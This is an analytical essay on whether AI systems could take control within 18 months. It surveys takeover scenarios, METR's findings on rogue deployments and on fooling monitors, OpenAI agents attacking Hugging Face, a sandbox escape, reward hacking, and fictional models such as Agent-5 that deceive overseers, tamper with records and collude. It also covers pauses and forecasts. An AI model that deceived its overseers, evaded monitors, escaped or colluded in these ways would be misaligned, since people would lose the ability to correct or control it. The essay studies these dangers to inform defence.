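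Developers find more problems when they look for them. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested leading models from six developers in simulations and found cases where models sabotaged code or assisted with fraud. Subtler faults appear in ordinary use. In work by Evans that Qureshi summarises, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. No single user could have noticed this difference. Evans thinks current alignment is a success for today's chatbots but nowhere near reliable enough for much more capable systems that make more important decisions.

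In the debate that Patel hosted, one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Erdil was over how well AI systems would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and whether it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo expects that misaligned systems will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil is more hopeful.

Present behaviour is some evidence of how future systems will behave, because they will probably descend from today's. Evans also thinks that training a model to behave well in narrow ways may make it behave well more broadly, just as narrow cheating can make its broader behaviour worse. But present models have never had a real opportunity to take power, so their record doesn't show how they would act if they had one. Reinforcement learning on longer and harder tasks could also change models' motives.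 In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra notes that the typical reward hack known six months earlier involved a single agent altering a test or finding an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating on projects that outlasted any one of them.

Another possibility raised in the debate is that misalignment would itself slow recursive self-improvement. AI systems that fake their research results do not produce better models, so a company would have to stop the faking before it could go much faster. This could delay an intelligence explosion and would give the company a strong commercial reason to work on honesty. These effects would offer less protection against a system that does excellent research and misbehaves only when it has something to gain.

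Christiano told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Combining approaches could improve the odds. If two approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. But many approaches depend on people or monitors noticing bad behaviour, so a system that could hide it might defeat several at once.

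Christiano describes the hope that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. The known methods would have to keep those systems honest until they find it. At the present pace, a few generations of models might take a year or more, but in an explosion they could take only a few months, leaving less time to find the solution.

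## How could people lose control, and could they regain it?

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises the takeover scenario that Christiano gave Patel. A group of AI agents working for an AI company gains effective control of the company, then copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally they overthrow the US government. Christiano's estimate of six to 12 months covers all of these steps, though he stressed that the timing is highly uncertain.

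### From a company to a government

The agents first have to act together against the company's wishes, which requires a way to communicate, little supervision and a shared aim. OpenAI's agents had all three when they attacked Hugging Face in July, but their aim was to pass a test. A takeover would need an aim that lasted after the task ended. A company can break up such a group by stopping the agents and wiping their shared files, but it may have to do this repeatedly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how secret groups of agents formed, disappeared and formed again over the summer.

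Next, the agents have to control the company's systems, including the computers that train and run models and the monitors that watch them. A company that automates its research will hand over much of this control voluntarily, because agents will write the security code and launch the training runs. People can reserve some permissions for themselves, and they can cut the power. A takeover is easiest to stop at this point, while every copy of the agents is still on computers that the company owns or rents.

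Copies that spread outside would achieve little on ordinary computers, because the strongest models require many expensive chips. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional misaligned system called Agent-4 treats escape as a last resort, because it would have little compute outside and no powerful allies. Data centre owners might also notice large jobs that nobody had paid for.

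The copies would then have to break into the computers behind banks, telephone networks and power grids, and keep control of them while the owners tried to take them back. Even two billion of Häggström's "billions of copies" would be a hundred times the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run, so they would need a hundred times as much computing power, or software a hundred times as efficient. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, software improves that much about 16 months after full automation. If full automation came in December 2027, that would be April 2029, ten months after the six-to-18-month window closes. The copies could make up part of the difference by seizing other companies' computers, and a takeover might not need billions of them. But expecting billions by mid-2028 means assuming either much earlier automation or a much faster intelligence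 explosion.

AI systems might be able to outmatch a government without defeating its army. Gibbs reports Christiano's suggestion that they could create confusion while the government was trying to shut them down. The public would not know whether the trouble came from AI itself or from a government or technology companies abusing it. The government would need public support just when it was hardest to explain what was going on. Officials who already had evidence and a plan would be in a much better position.

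### How far could agents get in early 2026?

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the assessment's findings on "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

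METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR did not estimate how many days or weeks a deployment could last. Its findings suggest that a small one might last until someone looked for it, and a large one until the company took it seriously.

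METR had a fairly modest motive in mind, which was to finish a task or appear to finish it. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits for this reason. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The agents were good at work that is easy to check, such as finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, which the later steps of Christiano's scenario require.

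A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The best models cannot do long chains of reasoning without writing them out, so a real model would have had to plan its deception in text that a monitor could read.

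METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The events at OpenAI that summer support the idea that agents could start such a deployment, since far more than a handful took part. They are weaker evidence that it would survive, because the groups Yudkowsky and colleagues describe did not last.

### Losing control without a fight

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine people losing control to a system that mostly follows the rules. In their "race" ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned system, Agent-5, under the supervision of an oversight committee. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It builds a tool for reading its own thoughts, which works in every test but falsely shows the thoughts to be harmless. The committee is easy to persuade because nothing bad has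 happened and China is only a few months behind.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 by December 2027, most of them for hours every day. It slants its advice and quietly trades favours. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Yet people are very optimistic, the economy is booming and politics is friendlier. The killing of humans comes in mid-2030, after robots have filled large parts of the world with factories.

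Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, which starts from roughly the same premises. In this ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, use to coordinate. The copies then have to send one another messages in English, which weaker models can search for lies.

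In Christiano's scenario, better computer security could stop the agents at several points. It would do little against Agent-5, because people willingly give Agent-5 access. To stop it, they would have to give up something very useful based only on suspicion. But for people to lose control this way, Agent-5 would have to mislead almost everyone who matters for more than two years, without one serious leak or accident. Senior officials would also have to start relying on a new system within weeks, which is the least believable part of the timetable.

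In the scenario, people lose their last chance in December 2027, which is inside the six-to-18-month window, although the killing comes two and a half years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured events moving at 65–75% of the scenario's speed. If events had kept to that pace, people would have lost their last chance between November 2028 and May 2029, after the window closes.

### Which losses could people reverse?

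Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found that the definitions differ on whether people could regain control. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

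| Degree | What happens | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | some harm or inconvenience | yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | great damage or suffering | yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | the most severe harm, such as human extinction | no |

The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation. If copies of a strong model escaped and disrupted banks or hospitals for weeks before people stopped them, that would be a bounded loss. In Christiano's scenario, both happen before a permanent loss of control, so people would have warnings, though perhaps only weeks apart.

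The *AI 2027* race ending is much harder to place on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, which measures harm largely by its economic cost. In early 2028, Agent-5 has done almost no visible damage, yet people have already lost their last plausible chance to overrule it. Stix and colleagues also leave the gradual disempowerment of humans out of their study because it is so uncertain. Their scale is a good guide to emergencies, but a government that relied on it alone could miss a permanent loss of control that happened while the economy was growing.

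Stix and colleagues' idea of a "state of vulnerability" covers this case better. Society reaches it when AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They recommend giving each system only the permissions that its task requires, which is sensible for a system that answers customers' emails but much harder to apply to one that runs all of a company's research.

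### Could people switch the systems off?

AI systems run on physical machines that people can disconnect. The largest data centres are easy to find and use a lot of electricity. METR's findings suggest that a company determined to regain control of its AI systems in early 2026 would have succeeded. The possibility of a shutdown also discourages AI systems from revolting openly, as it does in *AI 2027*.

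Switching off one company's computers could take just hours, but it works only if no copies of the AI are running elsewhere. Even a small fraction of the copies could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate is that OpenAI's computers could run two million AI researchers, so 1% of that compute could run 20,000.

People might also disagree about whether to shut the systems down. In the AI Futures Project's story, the US president orders the shutdown of Agent-4, which has already escaped. Agent-4 has its weights posted on every platform it can reach, so that any government with enough compute can run it. It then tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Countries without a strong AI system of their own have a reason to listen. A worldwide shutdown would then require governments that distrust one another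 to cooperate while the systems argued against it.

A shutdown would also do more harm the longer it was delayed. Today, losing every AI agent would set back AI companies and inconvenience many office workers. Once hospitals, banks and government departments had dismissed the staff who used to do the agents' work, a shutdown could itself kill people. A shutdown is therefore a strong defence in the first months but weakens every month afterwards, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

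### Power stations, factories and armies

AI systems need people to keep the electricity flowing, repair the cooling systems and make new chips. A system that killed or alienated those people before it had robots to replace them would soon stop working. This dependence protects people from extermination for several years, even if AI research speeds up enormously, because factories take time to build. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy does not produce a million robots a month until the end of 2028. Without trade with the human economy, it would take about a year to double in size.

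However, people can lose control to AI systems that still depend on their labour. Landowners depended on farm workers for centuries without taking orders from them. Agent-5 pays its workers very well and directs every detail of the construction through their phones and smart glasses. People could use their labour as leverage only if enough of them stopped work at the same time, knowing why they were doing it. That is difficult if, as Christiano expects, AI systems can recruit human allies and set people against one another.

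*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) makes the best case that armies would stop a takeover. As a company commander in the US military, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is locked up and not connected to the internet.

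Steckler sees three ways for AI to seize military power. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. He is responding to people such as Cotra, who expects that armed forces may come to depend fully on AI systems. He thinks armies change more slowly than they expect. Some US cavalry units were still on horseback in the 1940s, and the system that controls American nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and they need crews to launch them.

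This is a very strong objection to the idea that AI could take over existing weapons or build its own within 18 months, because no plausible procurement programme would replace much of the equipment in that time. The objection is weaker against persuasion and threats, because an army that AI cannot hack still obeys leaders who may be frightened, misinformed or in the habit of following AI advice. Troops would also find it hard to act against software running in commercial data centres in many countries, some of them allies.

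Steckler adds that a takeover is improbable because many unlikely events would have to happen together. That is true of any single route, but AI systems could try several, and one could support another. For example, a threat to the banking system could support an attempt at persuasion.

### Could other AI systems protect people?

People could use their own AI systems to defend against hostile AI. If they kept 95% of the world's compute, they could run 19 systems for every hostile one. These systems could watch networks, repair software and check one another's work far faster than human staff. People would probably win with that advantage, provided that the two sides' systems were about equally able and the defending systems were loyal.

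The AI Futures Project explores both conditions in its scenario. The president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other. In one week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to design. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president shuts it down. By then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has joined forces with China's leading model.

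The story is invented, so it shows only how such a defence could fail. In it, the honest model does help the government reach the right decision, but the delay makes the defence fail. *AI 2027* describes a related problem, in which most of the monitoring of Agent-5 falls to Agent-2, an older model that cannot follow what Agent-5 is doing. If a company spends three months checking a model before trusting it as a guard, the guard is three months out of date at today's pace of progress, and the equivalent of two and a half years out of date if progress is ten times as fast.

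The loyalty of AI guards is at least as uncertain as their ability. Models from one company share training methods and perhaps training faults, so copies of the same model make poor guards for one another. Rival companies' models would be more independent, but in both scenarios the American and Chinese systems conclude that they would gain more from a deal with each other than from serving people. Whether real systems would make such deals is unknown. OpenAI's agents readily helped one another in July, but they were all working for the same company on similar tasks.

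### Would anyone notice in time?

Every defence other than monitoring works better if people act early. Monitoring needs the least new equipment of all the defences. METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, although the monitors varied in quality.

The record since then is discouraging, and OpenAI missed other intrusions besides the Hugging Face attack. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that the company's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator in mid-2026 without OpenAI noticing. The company confirmed this in September. A government that learns of an intrusion into its websites months later cannot respond within weeks. These agents were not trying to overthrow anyone, and a system that was trying to do so would presumably be more careful.

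Governments could prepare in advance. RAND, a US policy research organisation, recommends that the US government develop tools for tracking the most advanced AI systems and the compute behind them, at home and abroad, and prepare "break-glass plans" for crises (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). Stix and colleagues also want emergency plans that officials can put into effect easily. Such plans might specify who can order a data centre to shut down, how officials would verify the shutdown, and which hospitals would need backup staff.

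Preparation of this kind is slow mainly because agencies have to agree on a plan and rehearse it. Eighteen months might be enough for a basic plan to shut down American data centres, but six months probably would not be, and an international plan would take longer. Early detection could therefore make the biggest difference on a short timeline, but only if work on a response is already under way.

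### Does the danger need an explosion?

In his November 2026 essay, Smith writes that almost every AI safety discussion he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent an explosion. He has grown "increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion we should be having".

In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he calls the misuse of AI in biology the most pressing issue facing humanity. Existing viruses and bacteria kill people by accident as they reproduce, but a person with AI's help could design one to kill on purpose. The wave of cyberattacks suggests to him that plenty of people would try. A malicious user with an obedient AI would be enough, without an intelligence explosion or a misaligned system. Naam can therefore doubt that an explosion is coming and still join a discussion of this danger.

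Smith's example shows that AI could be dangerous even if the argument for an explosion is wrong. It does not show that people could lose control of AI without an explosion, because the person in his example controls the system throughout and uses it to commit murder.

A loss of control could also happen slowly. Agent-5 succeeds because people come to trust and depend on it, which could happen over 15 years as easily as over 15 months. Slower progress would strengthen some defences, because people would have time to investigate faults, prepare emergency plans and build up-to-date AI guards. But it would weaken the physical defences. Armies that cannot hand their weapons to AI by 2028 might well have done so by 2040, and by then robots might be running the power stations. In an intelligence explosion, institutions would have too little time to react, but people would still be driving the trucks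 and flying the helicopters.

The computer scientist Narayanan gives a different reason to care about recursive self-improvement in particular. He expects that even when AI can do every well-defined task in a job, people will still be needed for the work in between, which is hard to specify. He regards this need for people as essential to staying in control, because each point where they have to step in is also a chance to check what the systems are doing. On this view, an AI company whose research ran entirely without people would lose those chances, and would be taking a serious risk even if progress did not speed up.

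## Could developers or governments stop in time?

The argument's last premise is that neither AI companies nor governments will stop in time. If people could rely on either to stop, they would foresee a loss of control and avoid it.

Stopping can mean withholding a finished model from customers, halting the training of new models, or halting the search for better training methods. Withholding a model limits misuse by the public but does little to slow an intelligence explosion, because the company can still use the model internally to develop better ones.

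### The stops of 2026

Developers and governments have both stopped AI models at short notice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also thought its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, OpenAI must slow development if a model could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to a Futurism story that lamplighter (2026) reposted as *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*.

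The story called the halt indefinite, but *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports a two-week halt. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month, it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

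The US government has intervened too. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

A company can halt training within weeks of an incident, and a failed test can lead to a cancelled launch. But the stops were short, and a company can still use a model for research after taking it off the market or cancelling its launch.

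### Why a longer stop is harder

A company that stops alone risks losing customers, staff and investors to companies that carry on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he called on the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the incentives but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. A slowdown that kept the companies in their present order would benefit the leader. Anthropic's interest in such a slowdown is a good reason to let someone other than Amodei set the pace, but it is not evidence that the present pace is safe.

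Governments face a similar problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the US and Chinese governments each think they must not let the other build it first, both will keep developing AI even if each would prefer that both stop.

Outsiders may also learn of the danger too late, since companies use new models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. A company that knows of the danger may still fail to act. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began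 hacking outside systems. Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

New laws usually take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. A law proposed in December 2026 that took two years to pass and come into force would take effect six months after the six-to-18-month window had closed. To act sooner, officials would have to use existing powers. The June intervention suggests that they can do so quickly.

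### Christiano's case for stopping algorithmic work now

Christiano worries most about a company that wants to stop halfway through an intelligence explosion but would lose its lead if it did. Suppose its systems begin to misbehave and it pauses to investigate. If China has stolen the weights, or the methods for producing them, China can continue from the same point and overtake the company. Since the company's managers would know this in advance, they would probably keep going, even if they could see their models going badly wrong.

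The faster AI research moves, the more ground a company loses by pausing. If a rival had stolen everything the company knew, a three-month pause would let the rival gain three months of progress at today's pace, or the equivalent of 30 months if automated research made progress ten times faster. This assumes the rival has enough compute to keep up that pace. A rival with far fewer chips would gain less.

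Constantin reports that Christiano told Patel "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. They reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code, and could have taken most of the companies' algorithmic work. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. If such people can get in, a national intelligence service presumably can too.

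Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, for both the first stage of training and reinforcement learning, until they have secured their weights and research secrets. He thinks this would take months, possibly six to 12. A pause that began in December 2026 would then end between June and December 2027, in the first half of the window. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, a company that paused for that long would give up a 2.4-fold to sixfold gain. It could still sell its existing models and do safety research.

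He admits that few people share this view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but does not say how many do.

A pause cannot protect what intruders have already copied. It would also do little to stop rivals from finding the same methods themselves, and Christiano concedes that algorithmic ideas spread even without theft. His case is strongest for methods that companies have not found yet, especially those that automated researchers would find in quick succession during an intelligence explosion.

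The security needed depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, giving far fewer people access to the weights, watching for disloyal staff, paying outside experts to attempt break-ins, and using confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights while a model is running.

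RAND judged that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over the coming years. Six to 12 months therefore sounds plausible for keeping out unsophisticated intruders but optimistic for keeping out China, the thief that matters most to Christiano's argument. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A large model's weights fill an enormous file, so a company can watch for large transfers, but a description of a new training method might fit in one Slack message. Researchers also have to discuss their methods to do their work.

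Barriers that stop people from copying a model's weights also make it harder for a misaligned system to escape, so better security would help even if nobody tried to steal the weights. The security work is therefore worthwhile whether or not companies pause while they do it.

### Pause now or later?

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI more than necessary. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she argues that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to keep it stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget something so useful.

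Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The objection, as worded in the heading of Patel's debate, is that "people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, political support for a pause is limited, and a government that uses it up before most people see the danger may be unable to get it back. If nothing went wrong during a year-long pause, many voters would think the year had been wasted.

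There is also a technical reason to delay a pause. Amodei says he opposed one in 2023 because models then could not deceive or plan well enough to be worth studying for these faults, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning could justify waiting for even more informative models. But if Christiano is right about theft, each month of waiting also increases the downsides of a pause.

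The risk of waiting depends mostly on how soon one expects an explosion. Erdil gives it a 20% chance before 2029, and on that estimate it is reasonable to spend 2027 building public support. Kokotajlo expects full automation in 2027, which may leave no later opportunity to stop. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for both views. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, so frightening incidents can change minds, but OpenAI resumed launching models within weeks of its pause.

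A company could try a pause without committing to a long one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others do not follow. The company could define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every other company. If the attempt failed, the company would fall a few months behind, which is a fairly small loss at today's pace. Deciding whether rivals had followed would be difficult. Irving acknowledges that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

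Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who opposes telling AI researchers simply to quit and raise the alarm. Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment, according to a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). As a fallback, he wants those companies to be able to build powerful AI well before anyone else and spend their lead making it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this fallback amounts to an openly nationalistic race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up. Because the lead would give no time for safety work if a rival could steal it, the fallback also needs security that Christiano says the companies lack.

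Kokotajlo and Erdil make different forecasts, but they agree that the world needs a plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty to make superintelligence go well.

### Which brakes exist already?

The quickest new safeguard is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. This is the first of three steps in Amodei's September plan. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and in October it gave six METR staff this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with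 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Embedded evaluators could notice a dangerous acceleration within days, which makes them useful on even the shortest timeline. But they can only warn people who might order a company to stop, and a delay of a month or two in acting on that warning would matter a great deal if the whole intelligence explosion took six months.

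Companies' own thresholds can work just as fast, as OpenAI's did in August. But they depend on the company's judgment. Anthropic decides when it has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and outsiders already disagree with the company.

An agreement among the companies would remove much of the fear of falling behind. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call on the day he made it, though Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

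Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The lawsuit could easily outlast the 18 months, and until it ends, company lawyers have a reason to advise against any explicit deal. Regulators could issue guidance much sooner.

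The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments to regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes a one-page pact that sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start". The same day, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

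The accord took effect immediately but gives nobody the power to enforce it. If Parekh's account of June is right, the US government can act against a model within the six-to-18-month window, and the main obstacle is that it may be unwilling to. A serious incident could quickly change that.

Amodei wants Congress to require such safeguards. In June he called for mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he also proposed speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still does not want to stop AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

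The British government is more willing to talk about limits. In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Governments could agree on it within the six-to-18-month window, but a statement of principles would not stop a training run, and most of the leading developers are American.

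### What Chan and colleagues would add

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. They begin by proposing that companies send governments and auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, and how spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The reports would also cover which important research decisions AI influences, and any incidents involving internal systems.

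Governments could require independent tests before a company uses a new system internally. They could also place supervisors inside companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear plants and large banks. Since a few AI companies now host evaluators voluntarily, such oversight could probably begin within six months if a government had the legal authority.

Their second group of proposals would slow or contain the research. One is a limit on how much AI capabilities could grow in a given period. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure that growth, and METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the same benchmark scores. A limit of five times the old pace would be easier to enforce than a limit of twice the old pace, which would lead to repeated disputes. Even a rough index should reveal a breach of the higher limit, but by then people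 would have much less time to respond.

Companies might also have to run some automated research on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside computers. This would make theft harder and help contain systems that tried to escape. It would also cut AI researchers off from the live internet and require companies to rebuild much of their computing around the restriction. Chan and colleagues also want data centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs, so that officials could intervene without shutting down a whole site. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

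Their international proposals would take longest. They want countries to share incident reports, run war games, make clear how they would deter one another from racing ahead, and negotiate agreements to pace progress if necessary. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But a hotline would only let the two governments warn each other, and a government that agreed to slow down would want proof that the other had done the same. Chan and colleagues call for more research on how to provide that proof. An agreement reached within 18 months might therefore have to begin with crude checks, such as inspectors at the largest data centres.

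## How likely do forecasters think this is, and how good is their record?

Most published forecasts predict when AI will reach some level of ability. Very few people have estimated the probability that AI will take control by a particular date, and Christiano's estimate is the best known. He told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of a takeover in that year at significantly more than 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. Over three years, he put the risk near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

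Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). All the forecasts below date from November 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 16 Nov | superintelligence within a year | about one in three | development does not slow |
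| Christiano | 16 Nov | AI takeover within a year | nearer 10% than 1% | higher at full speed |
| Christiano | reported 18 Nov | AI takeover within three years | near 50% | companies take no proactive steps |
| AI Futures Project | 10 Nov | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 Nov | top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
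| Mowshowitz | 18 Nov | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | a little under 50% | – |
| Mowshowitz | 18 Nov | point of no return in 2027 | unlikely but realistic | – |
| Sentinel | reported 19 Nov | superhuman AI | about 2028 | – |
| Patel | 24 Nov | superintelligence | by 2030 | – |
| Kokotajlo | 27 Nov | intelligence explosion before 2029 | above 50% | – |
| Erdil | 27 Nov | intelligence explosion before 2029 | about 20% | – |
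| Erdil | 27 Nov | full automation | median 2040 | – |

Only Christiano and Mowshowitz forecast a loss of control. Someone could accept every other row and still expect people to stay in charge.

In August the AI Futures Project admitted that some of its forecasters had been ignoring possible slowdowns, although its documentation implied that they were counting them. Its forecasts now assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to matter would therefore lower the 35–65% to roughly 25–45%.

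Erdil's two figures are consistent, because a forecaster can think full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it and still see a real chance of something dramatic much sooner. In their debate, hosted by Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different.

### What do Christiano's numbers imply?

Dividing 10% by one in three gives a rough estimate of 30% for the chance that AI takes over if superintelligence arrives. The estimate is rough mostly because the one-in-three figure is conditional on development not slowing, while the 10% seems to include some chance that it does. If the takeover risk without a slowdown were 15%, the same division would give 45%, and if it were 20%, the result would be 60%.

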